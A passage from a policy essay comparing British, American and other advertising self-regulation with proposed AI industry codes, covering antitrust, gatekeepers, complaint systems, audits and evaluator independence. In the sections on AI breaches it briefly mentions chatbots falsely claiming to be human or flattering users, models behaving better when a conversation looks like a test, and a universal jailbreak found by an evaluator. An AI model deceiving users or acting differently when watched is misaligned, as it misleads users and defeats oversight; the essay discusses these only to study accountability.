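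CAP had already made its procedure fairer by then. CAP's original *Enforcement Notice* to tax repayment agents, from December 2023, promised to start targeted enforcement on 15 January against agents unwilling or unable to comply. The May 2024 revision said CAP might have a social media advertisement removed if the agent had received notice and failed to correct it within a reasonable time, or if CAP could not contact the agent. CAP's 2025 procedures normally allow two to five working days for a reply. CAP can still act without notice against advertisements that are clearly fraudulent or likely to endanger health or safety.

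These changes would probably have spared Tax Returned its lost season, but they do much less to address the court's objection to CAP's power. Under the 2025 procedures, an advertiser who disagrees can take its argument to a senior executive in CAP's compliance team, then to the team's manager, and finally to CAP's policy director. The director may consult colleagues at the ASA, but nobody outside the staff shared by CAP and the ASA makes the decision.

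The ASA Council has stronger legal support. In *Regina ex parte Matthias Rath B V, Matthias Rath Ltd* (2000), the High Court held that the ASA's adjudications were prescribed by law, because advertisers could find out in advance which rules applied and what penalties they might face. SCL's *High Court rejects judicial review against the ASA over broadband advertising* (2019) reports that the ASA also won a 2019 case over whether broadband that is only partly fibre can be advertised as "fibre". That case is weaker support because the dispute was about what "fibre" means to consumers.

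The CAP ruling also does not appear to affect broadcasting, where licence conditions supply the legal authority, or a platform's freedom to refuse advertisements under its own terms. It is less clear what CAP may do after the ASA Council has ruled, because the reported finding covers enforcement as well as adjudication, and CAP normally sends the ad alerts. CAP can ask for permission to appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

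The courts in the two countries considered very different conduct. Bliss had its case heard three times, with independent lawyers chairing the appeals, whereas Tax Returned learned of the complaint only after its advertisement had been removed. The law also differed, since the South African judges accepted a private agreement as a sufficient basis for the board's powers. Still, a self-regulatory body that wants gatekeepers to act against outsiders would be wise to notify the outsiders first and let people who did not write the rule decide the case.

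### When excluding a rival breaks the law

Colgate's complaint was also an attempt by one soap company to get a competitor's packaging withdrawn. The complaint may have been valid, but a group of companies could use the same process just to get rid of a rival. Antitrust law limits how far they can go.

The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, applies these limits to private rules for AI. Hovenkamp thinks a "naked" agreement between AI companies to restrain innovation, meaning one that restricts competition without being part of a legitimate joint project such as writing a technical standard, is unlikely to work. American courts have generally not supported these agreements, though Hovenkamp allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change that. The economic objection is that competitors who jointly decide how much to innovate will choose the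 amount that earns them the most money, which is probably well below what is best for everyone else.

The joint pause that several AI companies endorsed in 2026 comes close to this description. Its supporters would say they want to prevent a catastrophe, not to raise prices. That may well be true, but a pause would also, while it lasted, protect each participant from being overtaken by the others.

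Hovenkamp is much more hopeful about bodies that set standards. The United States has about 600 private ones, covering areas such as electrical equipment and fire safety. The Supreme Court first approved standard setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring, but became extremely suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s. Courts now apply the "rule of reason", under which a challenger must show that the body has market power and that its standard limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so disputes tend to be about its conduct.

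In *Eliason*, the leading case on conduct, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators challenged a foundation that had rejected its design. The court ruled for the foundation, whose requirements were reasonable and objective. Manufacturers could read them before selling a product, and states could use them in their own safety rules. The court said a challenger must show either discrimination against it or conduct that was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable as a whole.

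*Allied Tube* shows how companies can abuse a code to exclude competitors. Makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, organised a vote inside a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, regardless of merit. The association later reversed itself under threat of antitrust action, and plastic conduit spread quickly. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors submitted false statements that led an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve. Both organisations did serious technical work, which is presumably why companies wanted to manipulate their decisions.

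Advertising bodies try to keep competitors away from individual cases. CAP's member associations do not see or take part in the cases its staff handle. In South Africa, the High Court worried that members who fund the board might appear to have an advantage over outsiders. The appeal court answered that only 38 of the board's more than 335 direct and indirect members funded it, and that the people hearing appeals did not know whether either side was a funder.

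An AI standards body would need similar protections, and it would also need to be careful about what its rules require. Suppose that companies selling access to models on their own servers adopt a rule that nobody may publish a model above a certain level of ability. They could give a sound safety reason, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, but the rule would also remove some of their cheapest competition. A court would want to know whether tests supported the chosen level, whether developers who publish their models had a fair say in the rule, and whether those developers could meet the standard in another way.

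### The AI companies outside joint codes

The White House commitments of July 2023 bound only the seven American companies that made them, leaving out Chinese laboratories and smaller American developers.

*Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed a standards body for the industry. The talks followed a July essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join that authority, so an AI body that copied this feature would be considerably less voluntary than advertising self-regulation.

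Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Meta is too large a developer for a joint code to leave out, but binding it against its will would require either a law or gatekeepers willing to enforce the code. Meta is itself one of the gatekeepers that enforce Britain's advertising code.

People often cite competition with China as a reason not to bind anyone. Hovenkamp notes that Trump opposes restraints on AI development because he fears they would harm the American position. The argument is fairly strong against a long pause that only American companies observe, but much weaker against a safety test that takes a few days and catches faults a customer would want fixed anyway.

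Open-weight models raise a different problem. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, lets anyone download, run and alter the model. A joint code can bind the developer up to the moment of release. After that, thousands of people who never signed the code may have the model, and some may remove its safeguards. Even a conscientious signatory could not keep a promise to withdraw a dangerous model once it had published the weights.

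### Who could refuse to carry an AI model

A broadcaster can stop an advertisement because the advertiser needs airtime. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably the cloud provider, which rents out the large amounts of computing power that advanced models need. Its terms could require customers to follow a code, as British media owners' terms do with the advertising code, and it could cut off a developer that broke the code. This would work best against companies without their own data centres, which some of the largest developers have. A Chinese laboratory could use a Chinese provider, and users of an open-weight model could move it to another host or run it on their own machines.

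Cloud providers may also compete with their customers. Google sells computing power, runs an app store and develops its own models. If it cut off a rival under a code it had helped write, the rival would have obvious grounds for an antitrust complaint, and the dispute would be about whether Google had applied an independent ruling or one that served its own interests.

App stores are easier to avoid. Removing a chatbot from a store would make it harder to install on a phone, which could hurt a company that sells mainly to consumers. But the company could still offer the chatbot through a website, and businesses could keep building its model into their own software.

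Large customers can ask for more than a store can, because they can write detailed conditions into a contract. Andrew Frank's proposal for an AI review board relied on this power, with public bodies refusing to buy unapproved models. But a customer may want fewer restrictions. When Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, the gatekeeper was enforcing preferences opposite to what the company's code required.

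Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay when things go wrong. Hovenkamp points out that insurance companies often belong to standards bodies and sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet a standard. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover a hospital that used an untested diagnostic model. The hospital would then have a reason to avoid the model even if its developer had never heard of the code. Insurance is less promising for the catastrophes that safety frameworks describe, since an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit and a rich developer can go without cover.

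All of these gatekeepers would need to know what to enforce. British media owners can act on a ruling from the ASA Council about a particular advertisement. The 2023 White House commitments had no watchdog to issue such a ruling, so a cloud provider that wanted to help would have had to decide for itself whether a customer had broken them. The Seoul commitments would be even harder for gatekeepers to enforce, because each signatory sets its own thresholds. A provider with five signatories as customers might have to apply five different rules, and it would have no published rule to apply to Mistral.

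## How breaches are found

A media owner can refuse an advertisement that breaks the code, but somebody has to notice the breach first. In Britain a member of the public often does, and in the United States a competitor usually does. Each system is therefore likely to miss breaches that its usual complainants can't see or don't mind.

### A complaint to the ASA

Complaining to the ASA costs nothing. Under the ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, last revised in May 2026, the complainant sends a copy of the advertisement, or a link and a screenshot if it appeared online, and says where and when it ran. The complaint should normally arrive within three months of the advertisement's last appearance and make no more than three points. The ASA normally keeps the names of ordinary members of the public from the advertiser, but it always names competitors who complain. Competitors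 must also usually write to the advertiser first and allow five working days for a reply.

ASA staff then decide how far to take the case. They drop it if the advertisement does not appear to break the code, or if further action would be disproportionate. For a minor breach, they may send the advertiser advice without asking for a promise. In an informal investigation, they ask the advertiser to change or withdraw the advertisement. If the advertiser agrees, the ASA closes the case and publishes the advertiser's name, but no ruling.

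In a formal investigation, staff send the advertiser a summary of the complaint and give it five or seven working days to answer. The advertiser must produce the documentary evidence that the code already requires it to hold for any factual claim. Staff then draft a recommendation, and both sides can comment on it. The ASA Council decides from the documents, without a hearing, and the ASA usually publishes the ruling within 14 days.

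Few cases get that far. The ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* gives these totals for the year:

| Treatment of the case | Cases resolved in 2025 | Target, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 22,220 | 10, 15 or 20 |
| Informal investigation | 2,794 | 25 or 35 |
| Formal investigation | 383 | 60 or 115 |

Of the 383 formal cases, the council upheld 279 at least in part and rejected 30, and the other 74 ended in withdrawal. Across all cases, not just the formal ones, about one in 90 produced an upheld complaint.

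The ASA met its time target in 89% of formal non-broadcast cases, but the target for a misleading advertisement is 115 working days, or about 23 weeks. Taylor Wessing's *A visual guide to ASA rulings* (2025), a law firm's quarterly count, found an average of 167 days between an advertisement's publication and the ruling for the three months to mid-August 2025. The average for the previous quarter was 170 days (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The ASA tells an advertiser to withdraw an advertisement during an investigation only in exceptional circumstances, so a campaign that runs for a month or two will often end before the council rules on it.

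### A challenge before NAD

A challenge before the National Advertising Division (NAD) resembles a small lawsuit. Under the standard procedure described in BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), the challenger submits up to 20 pages of argument, plus evidence, and lists every claim it disputes. A competitor pays between $8,000 and $48,000 to file on this track.

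The advertiser has 15 business days to respond with its evidence. The challenger then has 10 to reply, and the advertiser another 10 for a final response. NAD may meet each side during the following 15 business days, and it has 20 more to write its decision. The steps total 70 business days, or 14 weeks, before any extension or request for more data. HBW Insight's *NAD Offers Complex And Fast Tracks*, a trade report from soon after the fast track began in 2020, says most reviews can finish in four to six months. The fast track, for disputes over a single simple issue, takes 20 business days.

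The public learns nothing about a case until it ends. NAD can refuse to open or continue a case if one side publicises it. The two sides can also agree to close a case before NAD shows the advertiser its decision. NAD publishes its final decisions in case reports at least ten times a year.

Of the 143 cases that NAD closed in 2025, 87 followed the standard track, 26 the fast track and six a longer track for complicated evidence, according to BBB National Programs. The other 24 were checks on compliance with earlier decisions. NAD listed 86 of the 119 new cases as ones in which the advertiser modified or discontinued the advertising, at least in part. It listed only six as ones in which all the advertising was supported by evidence.

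### What complaint counts hide

The ASA Council upheld about 90% of the formal complaints it decided in 2025, and NAD's figures are similar. These rates don't show that most advertising is misleading, because ASA staff remove weak complaints before the council sees them, and a company is unlikely to pay NAD's fee for a case it expects to lose.

Many advertisements may break the code even if the adjudicator upholds only a few hundred complaints a year. Suppose a country's advertisers run 10,000 advertisements and 500 of them break the code. Sixty draw complaints, and the adjudicator upholds 30. An auditor who checked all 10,000 would find breaches in 5% of them, but the published rulings would identify breaches in only 0.3%, leaving out 94% of the advertisements that broke the code.

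If the self-regulatory body then made complaining easier, upheld complaints might double to 60 without any change in the advertisements. The published rate would rise to 0.6%, and conduct would seem to have got worse.

Complaint numbers also depend on the size of the audience. In 2025 the ASA counted 15,137 complaints across 3,840 television cases, or about four each, and 20,728 complaints across 18,077 online cases, or about 1.1 each. A television advertisement can reach a million people in one evening, while many online advertisements reach small, selected audiences who may be the least likely to object.

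The ASA's 22,220 uninvestigated cases can include apparent breaches that staff thought too small to pursue. Staff also send some clear-cut breaches straight to the compliance team without investigating them first.

Some breaches prevent complaints. For example, a viewer who mistakes a paid recommendation for a friendly tip has no reason to complain about it. In a 2025 audit, the ASA collected 50,000 pieces of content from 509 British influencer accounts on Instagram and TikTok and checked a sample of the likely advertisements. It found that 57% followed the disclosure rules, 9% had unclear labels and 34% had no label.

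### Competitors as complainants

Competitors can spot a technical falsehood more easily than viewers can. A toothpaste manufacturer can test a rival's whitening claim, which few customers could do. But it will probably pay for a challenge only if the claim is costing it sales.

Canada's two codes on promoting medicines to doctors show the limits of relying on complaints and monitoring to find breaches. A lobby group for drug companies runs one code, and a board with members from industry, medicine and consumer groups runs the other. In *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, Lexchin (2023) counted 47 complaints reported by the two organisations between 2012 and 2021. Competitors made 40 of them, health professionals made six, and an individual made one. The board says it monitors medical journals and the internet, but none of its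 reported complaints came from that monitoring.

Lexchin concludes that the system protects fair competition between companies more than it improves their ethics. That seems plausible, since rivals have little reason to report a practice they all share. If every company played down side effects to the same degree, doctors and patients would suffer, but no company would lose sales to another.

The small total has other explanations too. The board reports only disputes that the two sides failed to settle between themselves. It also checks thousands of pieces of advertising a year before companies use them, which should prevent some breaches. Still, the equivalent British system received 148 complaints in 2020 alone. Britain's larger size isn't enough to explain the difference, so complaint totals probably depend a good deal on how each system works.

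### What audits find

An audit can find breaches without waiting for a complaint, because someone checks every advertisement in a sample against the code. Even so, audits of alcohol advertising have produced very different results.

*Predicting Regulatory Compliance in Beer Advertising on Facebook* (Noel and Babor, 2017) examined 50 randomly chosen Facebook advertisements from alcohol brands that sponsored the 2015 Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. The brands had posted them within a month of the game. Noel and Babor, then at the University of Connecticut's medical school, reported that 82% of the advertisements broke at least one of the alcohol industry's own guidelines. Half broke guidelines against linking alcohol with success or health benefits.

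Academics made these judgements, and the rules leave room for interpretation, so an industry panel might have read them more leniently. The sample is also small and comes from the weeks around one sporting event. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing* (Radoš Krnel, Levičnik and colleagues, 2023), which reviews this study and 13 others, cautions that the result does not generalise.

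The same review describes a study of 1,204 social media posts by Finnish and Swedish alcohol brands. Only seven posts, about 0.6%, broke the industry's codes, but about a fifth had features that could have broken Finland's stricter law. A high rate of compliance with a code may therefore just mean that the code restricts little.

The size of the problem also depends on what is counted. *Compliance with children's television food advertising regulations in Australia* (2012) recorded 951 breaches from 426 broadcasts of advertisements over two months. One broadcast could break several rules, some of which duplicated each other, and the same advertisements ran repeatedly. Two companies accounted for more than half of the broadcasts. The total is accurate as a count of breaches, but it is a poor measure of how many companies broke the rules. Most of the breaches were of mandatory rules, so making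 rules legally binding had not secured compliance either.

### The ASA's automated monitoring

The ASA has responded to the weaknesses of relying on complaints by looking for breaches itself. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects online advertisements and uses AI to flag those that may break a rule. Human experts review the flagged advertisements and decide what to do, and the ASA uses what they learn to improve the system.

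The system processed 59.6 million advertisements in 2025, according to the ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. The ASA's data scientists identified the cases behind 68 of the 298 formal rulings it published that year. Proactive work grew from 5% of the ASA's regulatory resources in 2012 to 45% by the end of 2025, more than the share spent on complaints.

Advertisers amended or withdrew 33,903 advertisements in 2024, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2024*, 94% of them because of proactive work with the monitoring system and 6% because of complaints. In 2025 the total fell by a third to 22,383, although the system scanned many more advertisements. The total depends heavily on which topics the ASA chooses to pursue, so the fall is not good evidence that advertising improved. The ASA separately reports 399 changes to advertisements for products other than prescription-only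 medicines, down 84%, which suggests that prescription-only medicines account for most of the total.

The system can also estimate what share of advertisements comply with the code. In a trial in early 2025, the ASA collected nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements for alcohol and related products and used large language models to check them against all its alcohol rules. It concluded that 96% appeared to comply. The main exception was alcohol-free drinks, where 48% of advertisements had possible problems, often because they did not clearly state the alcohol content. The Spirits Business reports that the ASA also used AI to find two Facebook posts by Jägermeister that broke its rules.

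The 96% compliance rate is hard to compare with Noel and Babor's finding that 82% of advertisements broke a guideline, because the country, rules, period and sample all differ. The ASA's experts reviewed the advertisements that the software flagged, so unless somebody also checked the rest, any breach the software missed counted as compliance. If it had missed breaches in one of every 50 advertisements it did not flag, the true rate would be about 94%.

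Software is better at finding a claim than at deciding whether it is true. Foot Anstey's *Marketing Matters* (2026) describes an ASA study of about seven million advertisements. Around 1% made an environmental claim, and about three quarters of those used absolute terms such as "sustainable". The ASA can use these results to decide where to look, but it still has to ask each advertiser for evidence.

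The ASA also needs access to the advertisements. In 2025 it secured commitments from Google and Meta to improve its access to their advertising libraries over several years. The platforms thus provide much of the material the ASA monitors, as well as some of its funding.

### AI breaches that outsiders can see

Some breaches of an AI conduct code are visible in what a model writes. If a company's behaviour policy says its chatbot must admit to being an AI when a user sincerely asks, a user who gets a false answer has seen a breach. The user can report it with a screenshot, much as a viewer would report an advertisement to the ASA.

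Users normally report a breach to the company that wrote the rule, and only that company can tell how many other users have had the same problem. A chatbot's answers are also private and vary between conversations. An investigator would need the whole conversation, the date and the model version, and might still get a different answer to the same question. Users also tend not to report what they enjoy, so a chatbot that flatters people against its maker's policy may get very few complaints, for much the same reason that viewers rarely report hidden advertising.

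Outsiders can test a model against its maker's published policy. They choose a rule, write conversations in which the model might break it, run each one several times, and compare the answers with the exact wording of the rule. People can judge the answers, or another AI model can do most of the judging while people check a sample. The testers can then report a failure rate for each rule, which is more useful than a collection of screenshots of individual failures.

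Finding rare failures takes large tests. Suppose a chatbot wrongly claims to be human in one of every 1,000 conversations where a user asks. A tester who tries 100 independent conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. It takes about 3,000 conversations to cut that chance to 5%. Yet if ten million users ask the question, about 10,000 of them will get a false answer.

A good test result may not hold after a company updates its model. It may also be misleading, because a model may behave better in a conversation that looks like a test. Testers also have to choose between typical conversations, which show how often ordinary users encounter a problem, and difficult ones, which show whether a determined user can cause it. Readers need to know which kind was used to interpret a 5% failure rate.

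NAD already checks some of what AI companies tell the public. In 2025, its own monitoring led to decisions on advertising for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Apple Intelligence. In one AI case that year, it recommended changing a productivity claim because the supporting study had measured only whether people felt more productive. Similarly, a survey showing that users are satisfied would not establish that a model follows its behaviour policy.

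Competitors could also help find breaches. An AI company has the staff and computing power to test a rival's released model thoroughly, and it may gain customers by exposing a failure. The Canadian evidence suggests, however, that it would not report a weakness that its own models share.

### AI breaches inside the company

A safety framework mostly contains promises about what employees will do before anyone outside the company sees the model. If a company promises to test whether a model can help people make biological weapons and then skips the test, outsiders cannot tell from the model's answers. They could run their own test after release and learn whether the model is dangerous, but not whether the company kept its promise.

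Incident reports are a poor guide to such breaches because a breach may not cause an incident. An incident can also happen without a breach, as Anthropic's chief executive argued was the case with the strike on the school in Minab. The company itself may not know the facts, as was true of Anthropic after the strike. A report of harm is a good reason to open an investigation, but investigators still need access to the company's records, and perhaps to its customer's.

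A leaked document can show what employees knew, but journalists usually cannot compel the company to release the rest of the file. If a leaked message shows that a team had not finished its tests, the company may have committed a serious breach, or the team may simply have finished a week later.

Employees are often the only people who know that a test did not take place. Yet in the ten years that Lexchin studied, neither Canadian organisation identified any complaint as coming from inside a company. Employees may have complained by other routes, or there may have been little to report. But a code that relies on employees to report breaches would need to make reporting much safer for them than existing advertising procedures do.

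NAD tells the advertiser who brought the challenge, which would deter most employees from complaining about their own employer. The ASA keeps ordinary complainants anonymous, but it may have to show their evidence to the advertiser, and it disregards any evidence they don't allow it to share. That works for a screenshot of a public advertisement, but an internal memo that only five people received could reveal who submitted it, even with the name removed.

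An AI complaints body could act on a tip without exposing the informant by using the tip only to decide which test records to request. It would ask the company for them directly, without revealing that anyone had complained, and would make similar requests at random so that a request did not point to an informant. Anthropic's promised outside review of its procedures could serve some of the same purpose.

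The ASA requires advertisers to hold proof of a factual claim before they publish it, so the ASA does not have to prove the claim false. An AI code could likewise require a company to keep dated records of every test it has promised and to produce them on request. A missing record would itself be a breach, and an investigator could establish it without a leak or a whistleblower.

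## Who judges a breach, and who pays them

When a complaint or an audit suggests that a company has broken a rule, somebody has to interpret the rule and decide whether it did. In advertising, the industry usually pays for this work. Advertising bodies have found several ways to keep that money from affecting the result, and some work better than others.

### Safeguards against capture

The ASA Council's independent majority can outvote its members from the advertising business, but may know little about the harm in question. Noel and Babor noted in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?* (2016) that two thirds of the council's 14 members were independent of the industry, but none had a background in public health or substance use. That lack of expertise might matter when the council judges whether a vodka advertisement appeals to 15-year-olds,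 though it hardly matters in a case about broadband prices.

The British levy keeps its payers anonymous and spreads the cost very widely. An advertiser that spends £10 million a year on posters and magazine pages contributes £10,000, which is less than 0.1% of the ASA's 2025 income. Even if the ASA knew that this advertiser was threatening to stop paying, it could ignore the threat. A similar threat from the digital platforms, which supplied about 8% of its income, would be harder to ignore.

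Published reasons let outsiders check whether a panel treats similar cases alike. Noel and Babor give an example from the Portman Group, an alcohol-industry body in Britain. It dismissed a complaint that cartoon characters on an Absolut vodka bottle would attract young people, but upheld an apparently similar complaint against a small brewery. There may have been a good reason for the difference, but readers can judge that only if the panel explains both decisions.

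### The ASA's independent reviewer

Since 1999 the ASA has also let advertisers and complainants ask an independent reviewer to look at a council decision, free of charge. They must point to a substantial flaw in the decision or the process, or produce relevant evidence that they could not have submitted earlier. If the reviewer agrees, he or she sends the case back to the council with a recommendation.

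Dame Janet Paraskeva reported in a 2017 audit of the ASA that some businesses wanted a proper appeal to a different panel. In its response, the ASA compared its system with those of 39 other advertising self-regulatory bodies. Eighteen sent reviews or appeals to a different decision-maker, and 13 sent them back to the same one. The ASA kept its system, arguing that a second panel of similar people would only replace one set of views with another, at extra expense.

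The ASA's main evidence was its own record. Out of some 510 cases that the reviewers had considered over 19 years, the council had refused to make any change only twice. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the council could refuse a change only when the reviewer recommended one, and the 510 include cases in which the reviewer found nothing wrong.

According to the ASA, the reviewer received 25 requests about rulings in 2017 and thought that 11 had merit. The council reconsidered nine rulings, reversed five, significantly reworded three and deleted one from the record. If 2017 was a typical year, the council reconsidered about 180 cases over the whole period and refused to change its ruling in roughly 1% of them. If the reviewers usually sent back only one case in 20, the council reconsidered about 25 and refused in 8% of them.

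Both rates are low, so the council is clearly willing to change its decisions. The record is much weaker evidence that the council is impartial. The ASA does not report how many of the successful requests came from advertisers and how many from complainants. A council that favoured advertisers could accept nearly every recommendation if advertisers had made most of the requests. The reviewers may also have learned which recommendations the council would accept. And nobody reviews a wrong decision if the losing side gives up. A member of the public with a minor grievance is more likely to give up than a company with a campaign at stake.

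### Complaints as a test of the panel

Researchers can test a panel more directly by complaining about advertisements that other people have already judged to be in breach. Noel and Babor collected several such tests in their review of alcohol complaint systems. They searched four databases but found only three peer-reviewed papers, all from Australia, so they also used reports by campaign groups, research institutes and the industry.

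| Place and date | Who first judged the advertisements | What happened to the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1986–87 | Members of the public | The industry body rejected all but one, on 16 advertisements |
| Australia, 1998–99 | University students | The researchers apparently never heard the result of 11 complaints |
| Australia, 2004–05 | An expert panel | The industry body upheld none, on 14 advertisements |
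| Five European Union countries | Young people, on whether the advertisement attracted them | The national bodies upheld five of 47 |

These results look terrible for the industry panels, but they depend on the first judgement being right. Teenagers can say whether they like an advertisement, but they are less able to judge whether it breaks a rule that may require more than their liking it. The Australian result from 2004–05 is harder to dismiss. Even if the experts were right about only half of the 14 advertisements, a fair board should have upheld about seven complaints. The board was either lenient or read the code quite differently from the experts, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

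The Marin Institute, a group critical of the alcohol industry, compared 78 complaints to the American spirits association between 2004 and 2007, all decided by the same panel under the same code. Complaints from inside the industry were 12.7 times as likely to succeed as complaints from outside. The panel was also three times as likely to find a breach if the advertiser had no seat on the association's board.

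Both figures could have innocent explanations. Companies employ lawyers who know which complaints will succeed, and firms large enough to sit on the board probably check their advertisements more carefully. But favouritism would produce the same pattern, and a difference in codes can't explain it.

Noel and Babor conclude that most industry complaint systems have serious conflicts of interest, though they warn that much of their material may be unreliable. But their review also reports that a Danish campaign group won 37 of the 59 complaints it made between 2000 and 2005, and that the ASA upheld most public complaints about alcohol at least in part. A body funded by industry can evidently still rule against an advertiser.

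### Narrow rules and lenient judges

A panel may reject a complaint because the panel favours the advertiser or because the rule is too narrow to help the complainant. Sing, Mackay and colleagues (2020) give examples involving both in *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand*, which examines 16 complaints between 2017 and 2019 about advertising unhealthy food to children. New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority, which is separate from the British one, has an industry-run governing board and gets its money from subscriptions and a levy.

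The authority's Complaints Board did not uphold 12 of the 16 complaints, and upheld only one under the code that protects children. Three others succeeded under the general advertising code, and advertisers settled two by removing the advertisement before the board ruled. These counts add up to 16 only if the 12 include some of the complaints that succeeded under the general code or were settled.

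The board most often rejected complaints because children would make up less than 25% of the expected audience. That threshold has the same fault as the American alcohol industry's 28.4% rule. Under the code, the board must also consider the appeal of the product, the appeal of the presentation, the audience, and how these three relate to each other. In practice, the board chose to require that all three point towards children.

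One bus shelter advertisement showed a schoolboy with a packet of teddy bear biscuits for his lunchbox. An appeal decision found that it targeted parents. The advertisement still broke the general code because it was socially irresponsible. The authority's judges were therefore willing to rule against the advertiser, but they read the children's code in a way that made it very hard to break.

In South Africa, the rules seem to have mattered more than who judged the complaints. Mahomedy and colleagues recorded 112 advertisements in Johannesburg in 2024 and chose nine. They then posed as ordinary members of the public and sent 11 complaints to four organisations. In their assessment, none of the complaints had a satisfactory substantive outcome.

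This is a poor measure of bias in the industry's Advertising Regulatory Board, which received only five of the complaints. The researchers deliberately sent some of the others to the wrong organisation to see if it would redirect them. Two of the nine advertisements raised no apparent problem. The board cleared two radio advertisements for alcohol because its code allows them from noon at weekends. Mahomedy and colleagues accept that the board applied the code correctly and blame the code itself.

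They have better grounds for criticising how the board handled evidence. It accepted a broadcaster's statement that two fast-food advertisements had never aired, and left the complainants to prove otherwise. It rejected one alcohol complaint as too late, then conceded that it was in time but said too much time had passed to find out which programme the advertisement had aired during. These decisions all helped the advertiser, but five complaints are too few to establish a pattern. The City of Johannesburg, the public authority that controls where billboards stand, did worse, leaving two complaints unanswered after more than a year and four reminders.

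The study also contrasts two earlier rulings. The board cleared chocolate milk in Barbie packaging, but found a health group's radio message misleading because it said without qualification that sugary drinks cause heart disease. Mahomedy and colleagues suspect a double standard. But the board was deciding whether packaging was aimed at young children in the first case, and whether a medical claim was accurate in the second.

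### Australia's rival panels

Australia has had two panels judging alcohol advertisements at the same time. The alcohol industry's scheme, ABAC, runs one. Two health organisations, the McCusker Centre for Action on Alcohol and Youth and Cancer Council WA, set up the other, the Alcohol Advertising Review Board, in 2012. *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation* (Martino, Miller and colleagues, 2017) reports that in its first year the Board received more than twice as many complaints as ABAC and upheld 68% of them, while ABAC upheld 7% of the complaints it considered.

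The industry and the health groups both had a stake in how many complaints were upheld, so industry control may not explain all of the 61-percentage-point difference. Three alcohol executives, one advertising representative and one government representative made up the committee overseeing ABAC, which had no independent chair until July 2015. The health groups wanted tighter limits on alcohol marketing, and a high rate of upheld complaints supported their case just as a low rate supported the industry's. These groups drew their 122 panel members from fields such as public health, medicine and addiction treatment, as well as law and marketing.

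The two panels also applied different codes to different complaints. ABAC's code mainly covered what an advertisement contained rather than where it appeared. If 60 of 100 complaints were about advertisements close to schools and 40 were about content, a panel with rules on both might uphold 48 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 68% overall. A panel with rules on content alone would have to reject all 60 location complaints, so it would uphold only 20% overall even if it judged content the same way.

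The success rate also depends on how complaints are counted. The health groups' 68% includes complaints that succeeded only in part. Of the 200 complaints that Noel and Babor report for this panel, 104 (52%) succeeded fully and 32 in part. They also report that an Australian industry panel upheld 42 of the 157 complaints it reviewed between 2010 and 2012, or about 27%. Those 42 were only 14% of the 304 complaints that advertisers attracted in that period.

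Even after these corrections, the industry panels look stricter with complainants than the health groups' panel was. The mix of complaints would have to be very lopsided to explain the gap between 68% and 7% without some difference in attitude. But the figures don't show which panel read its rules correctly. To find out, someone would have to give both panels the same advertisements and code, preferably with the brand names removed.

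### AI companies as their own judges

An AI company normally writes its own safety framework, interprets it, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and chooses the response. The High Court criticised CAP for combining very similar roles, even though CAP was judging other people's advertisements, whereas an AI company is judging its own models.

Internal judges can still say no. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft in which senior executives write the rules and a separate office enforces them. Its reviewers have handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019 and reason from precedent, as a court would. They once refused to let real-time facial recognition run on police body cameras. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, admires such systems but finds that they lack an independent person to check whether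 the company followed its process. The refusal is also hard to interpret without knowing how the other cases were decided.

Outside evaluators provide part of that check. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a universal jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request), and published the result. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had access to unreleased models from four companies for a month in spring 2026.

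Publishing an embarrassing result is good evidence that an evaluator is independent. But the evaluators tested models, and a flaw in a model does not necessarily breach the company's code. A jailbreak shows that users can defeat OpenAI's safeguards, but OpenAI would still decide whether those safeguards fell below the level its framework requires. Anthropic's promised outside review of its procedures would come closer to judging compliance than these tests do.

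AI companies also control evaluators' access to their models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an evaluator sees a model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and for one release at a time. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can pick another evaluator for its next model, whereas an advertiser cannot choose which members of the ASA Council hear its case or keep a strict member from returning the next year.

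Payment would add to the problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators with the companies that paid agencies to rate their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave low ratings risked losing the customer. An AI evaluator that takes no fee avoids this pressure, but it still needs a company's permission to do its work and can't operate if every company refuses.

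### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

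The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

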